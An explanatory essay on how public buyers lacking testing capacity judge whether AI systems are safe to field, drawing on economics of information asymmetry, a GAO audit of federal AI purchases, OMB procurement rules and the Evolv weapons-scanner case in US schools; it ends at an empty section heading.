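# How buyers without evaluation capacity judge whether an AI system is safe to field

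## What a buyer has to judge, and what it can use instead of its own tests

Governments buy much of the artificial intelligence they use from private companies. In 2023 US Senator Gary Peters said that federal agencies bought over half of their AI tools this way. The share is probably higher in local government. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that five of the cities could not develop AI systems themselves. Armed forces also buy AI-guided weapons from private companies. In each case somebody on the buyer's side has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use, often with no means of measuring its safety.

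A buyer can accept a system, reject it, restrict it to certain uses, or delay until better evidence arrives. One official whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed turned a system down because the seller called basic information about its performance "proprietary". Another city learned from a more open seller where the seller's autonomous drones were inaccurate, and wrote its rules of use to keep the drones out of those places. The US Army calls its formal version of this decision materiel release. The Army's *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* describes it as the assurance that a system is "safe, suitable and supportable". An older Army regulation provided for conditional as well as full release, and a companion pamphlet set out a procedure for urgent releases.

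Fielding here means putting a system into real use by the people the buyer bought it for, rather than trying it out. A system is safe to field if its risk of harm, for a stated use under stated conditions, is acceptable to whoever is entitled to accept that risk. Fielding is premature if it happens before the evidence needed for the intended use exists, or despite evidence against it. It matters who is entitled to accept the risk, because that person may also be under pressure to hand the system over. The Army's new policy, for example, gives the release decision to the executives who are also accountable for delivering the equipment.

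### Safe for what?

A buyer has to judge whether an AI system is safe for a particular use. *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Burtell and Toner, 2024) compares the problem to that of drinking water. Everyone agrees that water should be safe to drink, but the agreement is useless until somebody has worked out what might make water unsafe, how to test for it, and which test results are acceptable. Researchers took decades to answer those questions for water. No single set of answers can cover AI, because a program that processes applications for housing assistance needs different tests from one that recognises wildlife in photographs.

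The same system can also be safe in one place and unsafe in another. Burtell and Toner give the example of an autonomous vehicle trained and tested in fair weather. Nobody can infer from those tests how it will drive in a rainstorm. Safety also depends on what the system is used for. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer once in fifty questions, a city might well accept that for questions about library hours but refuse it for questions about who qualifies for emergency housing, where a mistake does more harm. A buyer can therefore learn about its own case from a good result elsewhere only to the extent that the conditions, the users and the harm from a mistake are similar.

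Defence buyers' terms reflect this point. Test and evaluation (T&E) means measuring a system's performance (the test) and judging what the measurements mean for its use (the evaluation). A developmental test checks, during development, whether the system meets its technical specification. An operational test checks whether typical users can make it work for its purpose under realistic conditions. A drone can meet its specification on the manufacturer's airfield and still fail when a tired conscript flies it. Title 10 of the US Code, as published by GovInfo, defines operational test and evaluation as a field test "under realistic combat conditions", together with the evaluation of its results, to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". A National Academies glossary lists safety, human factors, training and the effects of the natural environment as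 parts of suitability.

A vendor claim is any statement by the seller about a system's performance or safety, including the results of the seller's own tests, however careful those tests are. Third-party testing is testing by an organization that is neither the seller nor the buyer, regardless of who pays for it.

### The parts of evaluation capacity

Evaluation capacity consists of skilled staff, test data, access to the system, facilities and time. A buyer needs all of these at once to test an AI system, but may have only some of them.

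Officials most readily mention a lack of expert staff. A privacy specialist in the study by Johnson and colleagues described asking sellers for their R-squared value, a measure of how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for, and not knowing whether the number they gave was good. *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (Autio, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), which Google Cloud funded, reports from interviews with US officials that government employees cannot judge the validity of AI results as well as trained data scientists can. Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird conclude that individual federal agencies lack the capacity to evaluate vendors properly and rely on the vendors instead. US government auditors have also found expertise missing.

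But hiring a statistician would not be enough. Johnson and colleagues found no standard test data for public-sector uses, so each seller reports results on its own private data and nobody can compare two sellers' figures. Cities could not test systems behind a seller's paywall until they had signed a contract. Sellers also refused requests for training data, for the models themselves, and for accuracy figures broken down by demographic group. The official who walked away from the "proprietary" system worked in a city that had a working review process but nothing to review.

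Some systems need more facilities to test than others. An office can try out a transcription tool on a laptop, but a field test of a weapon under realistic combat conditions needs a range, targets and soldiers. Buyers most easily overlook time, because they can have everything else a test needs and still not set aside the time to do it. Many of the cities' purchases were free or cost too little to trigger a formal review, so no one looked at them. Price is a poor guide to risk, since even a free tool can send residents' data to its maker.

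A buyer can have some parts of evaluation capacity and lack others. One city had bought a gunshot detection system and wanted to know whether it still worked, but the seller supplied no performance evaluations or guidance on how to do one. The city's staff had access to the system, so they invented their own measures and monitored it themselves. They could do this only after the purchase. Even full capacity is no use without the authority to stop a purchase. Reviewers in some cities lacked that authority, and systems that failed the city's standards went ahead anyway.

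### Why the seller knows more

Economists call this situation information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows more than the buyer about the quality of what is for sale. The classic paper on it, *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), uses the example of used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars to want to sell.

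In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. An average car is then worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. Lowering the price does not help, because at any price p up to 2 the average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though every sale could have benefited both sides.

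Public buyers still buy AI, so the market has not vanished in this way, but Akerlof's argument about incentives still applies. When buyers judge a product by the average quality on the market, the return on good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, and a company that spends heavily on safety cannot charge for it. Akerlof lists institutions that counteract this: guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which let customers retaliate if quality is poor; and licensing.

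His buyer eventually learns the car's quality by driving it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, described a harder case, which they called credence goods. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast these with clothes, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them, and wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it. A buyer cannot judge a credence good even afterwards. Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer can usually see that the repair solved the problem but not whether all of it was necessary, and that the expert who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair. They cite Domenighetti's 1993 finding that people in the Swiss canton of Ticino had on average a third more operations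 than doctors and their relatives did.

Some failures of an AI system are obvious, such as a chatbot crashing, but its safety is often a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge it just by using the system. When a gunshot detector misses a shot, it produces no alert, and the city learns of the shot only if somebody reports it another way. Burtell and Toner recount that an automated system in Michigan called MiDAS wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, and some of them lost their homes. An office that reads only the system's output can't tell a false accusation from a correct one, so somebody has to check the cases.

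An AI seller may not know the quality of its own product, although the economic models assume that it does. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, found that many companies selling AI to American local governments build on models from larger developers and cannot obtain details of the training data. Such a seller may give a sincere assurance, or sign a guarantee, about a system it understands little better than the buyer does.

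### What a favourable statement is worth

Suppose 100 systems are on offer and 20 are unsafe for the buyer's intended use. The sellers of all 80 safe systems say their product is safe, and so do the sellers of 18 of the unsafe ones. The statement is true for about four in five of the 98 systems described as safe, but it gives the buyer almost no information, because it lowers the chance that a system is unsafe only from 20% to about 18%.

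Now replace the statement with a test that every safe system passes and that lets through 20% of the unsafe ones. Then 84 systems pass, 4 of them unsafe, and the chance falls to about 5%. In general, if u is the share of unsafe systems on offer, b the share of unsafe systems that obtain the evidence and g the share of safe systems that obtain it, then

chance that a system with the evidence is unsafe = ub / (ub + (1 − u)g).

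The value of evidence depends on b, the chance that an unsafe system would obtain it, relative to g, the chance that a safe system would. Evidence is more useful the harder it is for an unsafe system to obtain, as long as safe systems can still obtain it. Its length, how official it looks and how sincerely the seller offers it matter only if they change b or g.

The formula also shows how testing for the wrong use makes a pass less reliable. Suppose 10 of the 20 unsafe systems are vehicles that fail only in rain, and the tester works only on dry days. All 10 pass, along with 2 of the other 10, so the chance that a passing system is unsafe rises from 5% to 13%. The chance also depends on the share of unsafe systems on offer. If that share is half, a system that passes the original test still has about a 17% chance of being unsafe.

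The seller of an unsafe system could fill in a favourable FactSheet about as easily as the seller of a safe one. FactSheets are forms from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, on which sellers answer 23 open questions and choose what to disclose. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets. Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance without a number. Others gave figures such as 90% accuracy in "internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used public data.

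In the worked example, only sellers of unsafe systems stay silent, so a buyer could infer from silence that a system is unsafe. Real silence is harder to interpret. Sellers told Kuehnert and colleagues that competitors could obtain whatever they wrote through public records laws, and this worries a company with a sound product just as much. A blank box on a form is therefore a reason to ask the seller again. Kuehnert and colleagues think agencies should use the forms this way, to open a conversation with the seller and not to assess the system.

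Partial evidence can still help a great deal when it is true. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could delegate decisions to AI systems from a pool containing some bad ones. Some participants saw each system's accuracy score but not its data quality score, which stood for how well it would generalise. They avoided bad systems at high rates, and the gain was enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems, though it shrank when bad systems dominated the pool. Another group saw both scores and delegated too little. They handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. The experimenters supplied the scores in this study, whereas a public buyer usually gets them from the seller.

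### Substitutes for the buyer's own tests

A buyer that cannot run the test itself has seven other things to go on, and it can combine them.

- The seller's evidence, meaning its documents, demonstrations and test results, is the cheapest to get and the easiest for an unsafe system to have.
- Other buyers' experience comes from real use, but under those buyers' conditions, and it is worth little if none of them measured anything.
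- Hired testers sell third-party testing for a fee, and the buyer then has to judge the tester, perhaps by its accreditation, which is formal confirmation by an authorised body that a tester is competent.
- State laboratories can spread the cost of scarce staff and facilities over many public buyers.
- Legal approvals establish that a reviewer found the system or its intended use lawful, which may or may not have involved measuring how it performs.
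- Trial purchases let the buyer's own people use a few units or a short subscription on their own ground, although a handful of successful runs can easily miss an occasional failure.
- Contract terms can oblige the seller to pay, repair or take the system back if it fails, and a seller that knows its system to be unsafe has the most reason to refuse them.

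## Thirteen AI purchases by US government agencies

Federal agencies have far more money than city governments, but they can be just as short of evaluation capacity. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers 13 AI purchases. The Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security each made four, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) made three, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys common goods and services for the rest of the government, made two. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge. The audit is good evidence of how agencies judged what they were buying, but only indirect evidence of whether the systems were safe, because the auditors did not test them.

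The auditors chose the 13 purchases for variety, from an office chatbot to targeting software for combat vehicles, and they warn that the sample does not represent all federal purchases. To identify common problems, they interviewed officials at these four agencies and at the Department of Commerce, kept the problems that most of the five raised, and then confirmed that each problem existed at all five. Two of the problems were a shortage of technical experts and uncertainty about how to test AI. Both are clearly widespread, but the method can't show how many purchases they affected or how badly.

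### Choosing a seller without experts

An agency needs criteria for scoring bids before it can compare them. The VA wanted a system called Automated Decision Support to help assess veterans' claims for benefits. Its officials told GAO that they struggled to set effective criteria because they had too little technical expertise, a problem that arises before any system is tested. If nobody at the agency knows which errors matter most, such as overlooking a document that supports the veteran's case, the agency will not ask bidders how often their systems make those errors.

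Even an agency with experts would have no standard test to apply, as officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, confirmed to the auditors. The shortage of experts also affects agencies after the purchase. The federal cybersecurity agency relies on specialists to oversee the seller of software it bought to flag unusual activity on computer networks. Officials there said that trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts had delayed their work.

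Price is much easier to judge. When the Army sought targeting software for the XM-30, a new infantry combat vehicle, it received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army rejected them, a decision that did not require a data scientist.

### What the contract let the buyer find out

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help write hazard mitigation plans, in which local communities set out how they will reduce damage from future disasters. Officials told GAO that negotiating a new contract would have made them miss key deadlines, so they used an existing one. That limited the AI terms they could include, and they could not require the seller to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. FEMA may still have been free to test the tool itself, but an agency short of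 experts depends on the seller for much of that work.

FEMA had reason to hurry. Senior VA officials said that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, by which time the product is no longer innovative. A product that was sound two years ago may also be worse than those now on sale. But using the existing contract to save time left FEMA with less evidence after the purchase.

GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the seller included a customer-support chatbot as an extra that GSA had not asked for. A chatbot that answers questions about maintenance is unlikely to do much harm, but sellers can add riskier features in the same way. An agency that has not said what a feature is for has no standard to test it against. GAO says such offers give agencies new capabilities sooner, but warns that buying without contract terms covering AI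 leaves an agency more exposed to "model drift", a decline in a model's reliability over time.

Maven is a much more consequential system, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses to analyse imagery and identify potential military targets for people to assess. The Department of Defense first paid for Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as fast as possible. Officials then found they could not hold sellers to account for each week's work. They have since begun to write measures of model performance into their requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. A contract can move risk to the seller only if the buyer can show that the seller has broken it, so it needs a numerical performance target and a way to measure it.

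Some contracts go further and forbid the buyer to evaluate the product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly signed a licence for a generative AI product with a clause barring any "test or review" of it. The school, which had AI governance scholars on its staff and a standing AI committee, got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations, but a buyer with fewer lawyers could easily have accepted it. The clause may have been just standard wording in the seller's form.

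### What buyers learned and did not write down

FEMA also bought a model that assesses damage to buildings from aerial images taken after a disaster. Its staff found while using it that the model did poorly at telling different types of dwelling apart. They also expected it to be less accurate on images from regions outside its training data. The staff told the seller about these weaknesses, but GAO found that they had kept no record of doing so, and FEMA extended its use of the seller for another 12 months. An emergency official in another part of the country could have used the same contract without hearing of either problem. FEMA also could not share the model's results with other federal and state bodies, which might have noticed errors, because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract.

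The VA handled one purchase somewhat better. It hired a company to develop the SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine, which searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking so that crisis responders could step in. The VA retired the system in January 2023, before it entered production, after officials decided that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Outsiders can learn little about safety from this decision because it was about value for money, but comparing the system with existing tools was useful. The officials left no account of what they learned, even though the VA has several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

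Officials at all four agencies in the audit said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. None of the agencies required staff to record what they learned, and none had a routine way to pass it on to the next buyer.

By February 2026 FEMA had retired both of its tools. GAO reports the retirements without giving reasons, so they do not prove that either tool failed.

### The White House rules

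In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), which addresses many of these problems through a mix of requirements and advice. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that they renew after that date. Agencies signed all the contracts in GAO's sample before then, so they broke none of these rules by signing.

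| What the agency should do | Force of the rule |
|---|---|
| Test proposed systems while comparing bids | Duty, "to the greatest extent practicable" |
| Ask for demonstrations in conditions close to real use before inviting bids | Advice, where practicable |
| Secure a contractual right to monitor and evaluate the system regularly | Duty |
| Obtain the access and time it needs for its own evaluation | Duty, though it may let the seller run the tests under close watch |
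| Use test data that the agency itself has defined | Duty, whenever it conducts an independent evaluation |
| Keep the test data from the seller and make it resemble real use | Advice |
| Make new versions meet a performance standard before release | Encouraged |
| Require notice before the seller adds AI features | Advice to consider it |

An agency without experts or test data can truthfully say that testing before the award was not practicable, which weakens the duty to test. GAO also lists this duty among the things that agencies are "encouraged" to do, although the word in the memorandum is "must".

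The rules also have gaps in areas where some of the 13 purchases went wrong. OMB exempts AI that is part of a national security system, which probably covers Maven. It also exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, and a seller might argue that this exemption covers a maintenance package with a chatbot. The rules cover renewals of older contracts but do not mention new orders under them, so an agency in a hurry might still do as FEMA did.

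### Why the seller should not see the test data

Suppose a model assesses damage correctly in 70% of new photographs. An agency tests it on 1,000 photographs, but the seller used 600 of them to train the model, which now gets all of those right. It also gets 280 of the other 400 right, so it scores 88%. A rival model that is right on 84% of new photographs, and was not trained on any of the test set, scores about 84%, so the agency buys the worse model.

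Ho and colleagues call this problem data leakage. It can happen by accident, since the agency may have taken its photographs from a public collection that the seller also used. A seller who knows the test can also keep trying versions of its product until one passes, which may be partly luck. In either case more unsafe systems pass, so a pass gives the buyer weaker evidence that a system is safe.

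Test data hidden from the seller can still come from the wrong conditions, such as photographs from the one region where the seller had trained FEMA's damage model. OMB therefore also advises agencies to make the test data as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use.

A public buyer has an advantage over the seller in test data. A benefits office holds thousands of decided claims that no seller has seen, from the people the system will serve. The office still has to protect claimants' privacy and check the old decisions, since otherwise a system that copies its past mistakes would score well. But much of this work needs experienced claims staff, whom the office already has, and only some of it needs data scientists.

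Test questions are harder to keep secret when the software runs on the seller's computers, because the agency has to send the questions to the seller. They may no longer be secret when the agency repeats the test three months later. Agencies can reduce this risk by running the system on their own networks, which OMB tells them to consider, or by writing new questions for each test. OMB also tells agencies to include contract terms that forbid sellers from training commercial models on non-public agency data without consent.

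### Small contracts and repeated tests

Maven's officials changed how they chose sellers as well as what they put in contracts. They told GAO that they had awarded relatively small contracts to several AI companies and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. A small contract gives the buyer the access that sellers refused to give the American cities before the cities signed contracts. A buyer with several such contracts can also test rival products on the same data, which the cities could not do. A bad choice costs little at this stage, and a company that refuses to answer questions risks losing the larger contract to one that answers them.

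A trial can miss dangerous mistakes, especially if it is small. If a system makes such a mistake in 2% of cases, a trial of 50 cases has a 36% chance of showing none, and a trial of 200 has about a 2% chance. The winner's score also probably overstates its performance somewhat, because luck helps decide which of several similar products comes first. A second test of the winner on new cases would correct for this. GAO relies on officials' account of Maven's trials and gives no figures for how the products performed, so the case for the method rests more on its logic than on measured results.

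GSA took a similar approach for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to several companies' generative AI models. GSA tests the models for reliability before it awards multiyear contracts, and it repeats performance tests over time. GSA officials told GAO that they need the repeated tests to decide whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Repeated tests also matter for safety, because a seller can replace a model after the purchase, and the original results then describe a product the agency no longer uses.

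One team's tests can serve many agencies, but the results are necessarily general. A model that is reliable on a broad set of questions may still misread the rules for one kind of benefit. GSA officials said that uses with serious consequences need more testing.

Trials can do harm if they involve real cases. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that federal rules exempt pilot projects from the full set of safeguards if they are small, short and centrally tracked. Agencies must still let participants opt out when possible and apply the safeguards where practicable. The exemption makes it easier to gather evidence before a large purchase, but a pilot's mistakes still harm the people whose claims it handles.

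### Missing documents for systems already in use

GAO's cases cannot show how common these gaps are. The inventories of AI uses that civilian agencies publish give a broader picture, but a rougher one because the agencies report on themselves. In the 2024 inventories, they listed 1,757 systems and judged 227 of them likely to affect people's rights or physical safety. Commercial sellers alone had developed more than half of the 227. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* reports that agencies had no documentation of the training and evaluation data for at least 25 of the 227, and no access to the source code for at least 105. Agencies left the documentation question blank for 51 systems and the source code question blank for 60. Among the systems for which they answered, about 14% lacked documentation and about 63% lacked source code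 access.

The smaller figure is probably more worrying. Few buyers could tell from a model's source code how often it will be wrong, but a description of the data can show them that the seller developed the model on people or conditions unlike their own. Customs and Border Protection and the Transportation Security Administration had no documents on the quality of the data behind algorithms that scan travellers' bodies for threats. The VA's health service was acquiring a model to predict chronic disease and reported that it was "unclear how the company obtained the data" from veterans' medical records.

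Sellers reply that such requests can go too far. The US Chamber of Commerce told OMB that the government should not ask for specific training data, and Palantir, a large supplier of AI to the government, argued against rigid documentation forms. Sellers told Gizmodo that in most cases it is enough to provide a scorecard, which describes a model's data and methods in general terms without giving away trade secrets. Cari Miller, a co-founder of the non-profit AI Procurement Lab, called scorecards "only a starting point" for high-risk systems. The sellers' worry about secrets is reasonable, but it is also a reason to let buyers test systems, since an agency that can run a system on its own data, hidden from the seller, has less need to see the seller's data.

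The 2025 inventories list more than 3,600 uses, of which agencies labelled 445 "high-impact". Under a companion memorandum by OMB, this label applies when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people, and agencies must test such systems before use. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Contractors were involved in developing 72% of the operating uses for which agencies stated who developed them. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 318 high-impact uses, some not yet in operation, for which agencies stated nothing about testing before use. Agencies reported finished testing for 45 others and testing in progress for 82. An agency that left the entry blank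 may still have tested the system, but other buyers can't learn anything from a blank entry.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the VA filled in the missing entries for its 90 operating high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy together took the high-impact label off three uses, so they no longer had to test them. Two of the three were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the change may well have been correct. Five departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had published no update when FedScoop reported.

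Much therefore depends on who applies the high-impact label and how. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact, then decided they were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, argues that it is hard to determine whether AI is the principal basis when an official decides with its advice, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

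### Whether the agencies have acted

GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases and submit them to a shared repository that GSA manages. All four agreed. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026, and k4i's *Federal Agencies Are Buying AI Fast—and Making Expensive Mistakes* gives 1 August as the VA's target. In July 2026 GAO still listed all four recommendations as open, meaning it had not yet confirmed any action, though the agencies may have begun work. Even a full repository would not directly help the cities, because OMB restricts it to federal executive branch agencies.

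## Evolv weapons scanners in American schools and the New York subway

School districts are local bodies, so GSA's repository will not help them either. Many have bought Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner made by Evolv Technology of Massachusetts, to keep guns and knives out of their buildings. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, more than 800 schools in 40 states had it by November 2024. Several districts bought it while the detailed results of a field test that contradicted Evolv's main claim were still unpublished.

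### What Evolv said the scanner could do

People walk between two upright sensors without stopping. The sensors use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry. Software compares these readings with stored patterns, which Evolv calls signatures, and raises an alarm if an object looks enough like a weapon. A guard then searches the person.

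Ordinary metal detectors react to keys and phones as well as weapons, so people have to empty their pockets first. Evolv advertised that its customers could skip this step and claimed that schools would need 70% less labour than with metal detectors. *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023), an investigation by The Intercept, quotes the chief executive, Peter George, as saying repeatedly that the scanner had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs, and all the large tactical knives". In June 2022 an investor asked him whether Evolv would have stopped the recent school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. He replied that the scanner would find any weapon somebody carried through it, but the Uvalde gunman had started shooting before he entered the building.

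The scanner was attractive only if it both detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. A school can easily check whether it detects a particular gun by asking a police officer to carry one through, but no school can test a claim about all weapons. Even estimating how often the scanner misses knives would take many passes with different knives, and counting false alarms would take a normal morning with hundreds of pupils carrying laptops and binders. Few districts employ anyone who knows how to design such tests. Districts that waited to test until after the purchase were stuck with the scanners, because Evolv's school contracts ran for several years and gave the customer no right to cancel, as Holyoak (2024) pointed out in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* when the FTC took up the case.

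Districts could also ask each other about the scanners. Before Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools in North Carolina signed a four-year, $4.9 million contract, another district warned it that a Glock pistol had passed through the scanners undetected at the setting that district used every day. Motherboard's *The Least Safe Day*, which draws on thousands of Charlotte-Mecklenburg's emails, reports no sign that Charlotte ever asked for more information about how the scanners worked.

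### The NCS4 report

In March 2022 Evolv began to cite what looked like third-party testing. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), at the University of Southern Mississippi, had published a report giving the scanner 2.84 out of 3. Evolv described the report as validation by a "fully independent third party".

Most of what outsiders know about the report comes from IPVM, a company that researches security equipment and is one of Evolv's harshest critics. IPVM obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents through public records requests, including a full version of the report that NCS4 released by mistake. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* cites emails about a late payment and a draft agreement that names Evolv as the "sponsor" of the test at a fixed price. Two people familiar with the costs put the price at around $20,000. Evolv also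 sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, at a listed price of $10,000 each. Neither Evolv nor NCS4 disclosed the payment for the test. Sellers often pay for third-party testing, but buyers can't take the payment into account if they don't know about it.

The test took place in Columbus, Ohio, in October 2021. Evolv had drafted the scoring criteria and sent NCS4 the final version the day before. Evaluators then carried weapons through the scanner, which they had set to one of its highest sensitivities. It detected 53% of the knives overall and none of some types. BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, or about ten. With so small a sample, the true detection rate for large knives could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, but the misses are enough to refute a claim that the scanner detects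 all of them.

The scanner did much better with guns, catching almost all of them, but it detected micro-compact pistols only 92% of the time. An evaluator noted that it had caught all of these pistols until the testers made the conditions harder. NCS4 did not test laptops, umbrellas or other large harmless objects, so a school could learn very little about false alarms from the report.

The public version left out the detailed results for knives and small pistols. It combined eight kinds of metal detection into an average of 2.7 points. Knives had scored 1.3, which fits that average if the other seven kinds averaged 2.9. The overall score also included items unrelated to finding weapons. IPVM notes that a red tablet icon showing a failed connection counted as much as detecting knives. The public version also omitted the evaluators' recommendation of "full-transparency to potential customers".

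According to IPVM, the report went through at least 14 drafts over several months, and Evolv's changes cut its length by more than half. An Evolv vice-president changed "will" to "may" in a statement that umbrellas and similar objects will cause false alarms. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 to delete a low score for the audible alarm. NCS4 refused, although it had already removed another score that Evolv had called low, explaining that the evaluators had not observed that feature adequately.

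Evolv and NCS4 deny that the company rewrote the results. Evolv's marketing chief said the company never asked for changes to scores, which seems inconsistent with her own request. NCS4 said Evolv had used tracked changes only to give feedback, and that the evaluators approved any changes to their comments. It also said its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities". If so, Evolv was wrong to advertise the report as validation, regardless of who edited it.

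Evolv says it keeps the details private because they would give attackers a blueprint. This argument has some force as a reason to say little in public, since a pupil who knows that knives often get through might bring one, but it does not justify advertising that the scanner finds everything. Evolv also said that customers could read the full report if they asked and signed a confidentiality agreement. A school board that has seen a score of 2.84 out of 3 has little reason to ask for another version. Columbus City Schools, in the city where the test took place, told a local television station that it had not received the report before it bought scanners. Charlotte could not tell the television station WCNC Charlotte when it had learned of the results, though it praised Evolv for being open about the scanner's limits.

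Evolv had also said that the British government had tested and approved its technology. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* reports that the BBC later found this was untrue.

### The knife in Utica

The school board in Utica, New York, spent about $3.7 million on scanners for 13 schools in March 2022. A state programme reimbursed 93 cents of each dollar, so the district paid around $260,000 and had less reason to be careful. Blad (2023) reports in *Schools Turn to AI to Detect Weapons* that the superintendent at the time told the board the system would detect all weapons, including knives. The district's later leaders concluded that he was mistaken.

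The district had a warning in October, soon after the scanners went in, when a police officer attending a parents' evening walked through one twice with his service revolver and it did not react. On 31 October a student carried a hunting knife in his backpack through a scanner at Proctor High School and repeatedly stabbed another student, Ehni Ler Htoo. The knife was seven inches long according to the FTC and more than nine according to the BBC. Either length makes it the kind of large knife George had said the scanner would recognise.

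The Intercept reports that after the officer's complaint, Evolv told the district to turn the scanners up to their highest sensitivity, and that one then identified a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb. If so, the knife may have passed through at the highest setting. The FTC says the district raised the sensitivity after the stabbing, which would mean the scanner missed the knife at a lower setting, a less surprising failure. According to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*, the FTC said the higher setting doubled the false alarm rate to 50%.

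The district replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors for about $250,000, nearly as much as its own share of the original purchase. It kept Evolv in its 12 other schools because it could not afford to replace those scanners too. Staff in those schools later found three more knives on pupils, each time because somebody had reported it. The pupils said they had walked straight through the scanners. Brian Nolan, who had become acting superintendent ten days before the stabbing, said the district's investigation had found that the system "was not designed to detect knives". Evolv did not answer the BBC's questions about the case, but it said elsewhere that no system stops every threat and that schools should use several layers of security. Htoo sued Evolv, the district and the city.

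### Why one error rate says little

A scanner's sensitivity setting determines how closely an object must resemble a weapon to trigger an alarm. Some knives give readings much like those of a laptop or a metal water bottle, so no setting separates them perfectly. Raising the sensitivity catches more weapons but also stops more unarmed people, which slows the queue.

Suppose 10 people in a crowd of 10,000 carry a weapon. At a low sensitivity setting, the scanner might flag 5 of them and 400 unarmed people. At a high setting, it might flag 9 of them and 2,500 unarmed people. A seller could truthfully advertise the 4% false alarm rate from the low setting and the 90% detection rate from the high one, but no customer could get both at once. A buyer therefore needs both rates from the same test, at the setting it will use.

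Better software can reduce both missed weapons and false alarms, and Evolv says its updates do this. But in 2023 the company introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives, and told customers that it would give more false alarms, would still miss some knives and might require more staff. Schools that chose this setting therefore gave up some of the savings Evolv had advertised.

The false alarm rate also has two common definitions, which can give very different figures. One is the share of people scanned who set off a false alarm, which determines how long the queue is. The other is the share of alarms that are false, which helps a guard judge how seriously to take the next one. In Dorchester County, Maryland, the scanners gave 250 false alarms for every real one over a school year, so more than 99% of alarms were false. Guards who see mostly false alarms day after day may well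 search less carefully.

Counts of weapons found are even less informative. Evolv said its customers "tagged" 93,000 guns and 83,000 knives in 2022, but gave no figure for weapons missed and did not say how many of the guns belonged to police officers. Districts often point instead to a fall in the number of guns found in their schools. Atlanta's schools confiscated 30 guns by April in one school year and 7 by the same point in the next, after installing scanners at some entrances. Pupils may have stopped bringing guns, which would be a success even if the scanners detected few guns, or more guns may have gone unnoticed. Charlotte also saw a sharp fall, but Motherboard found that it had begun months before the scanners arrived, perhaps because of an anonymous tip line.

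### The New York subway pilot

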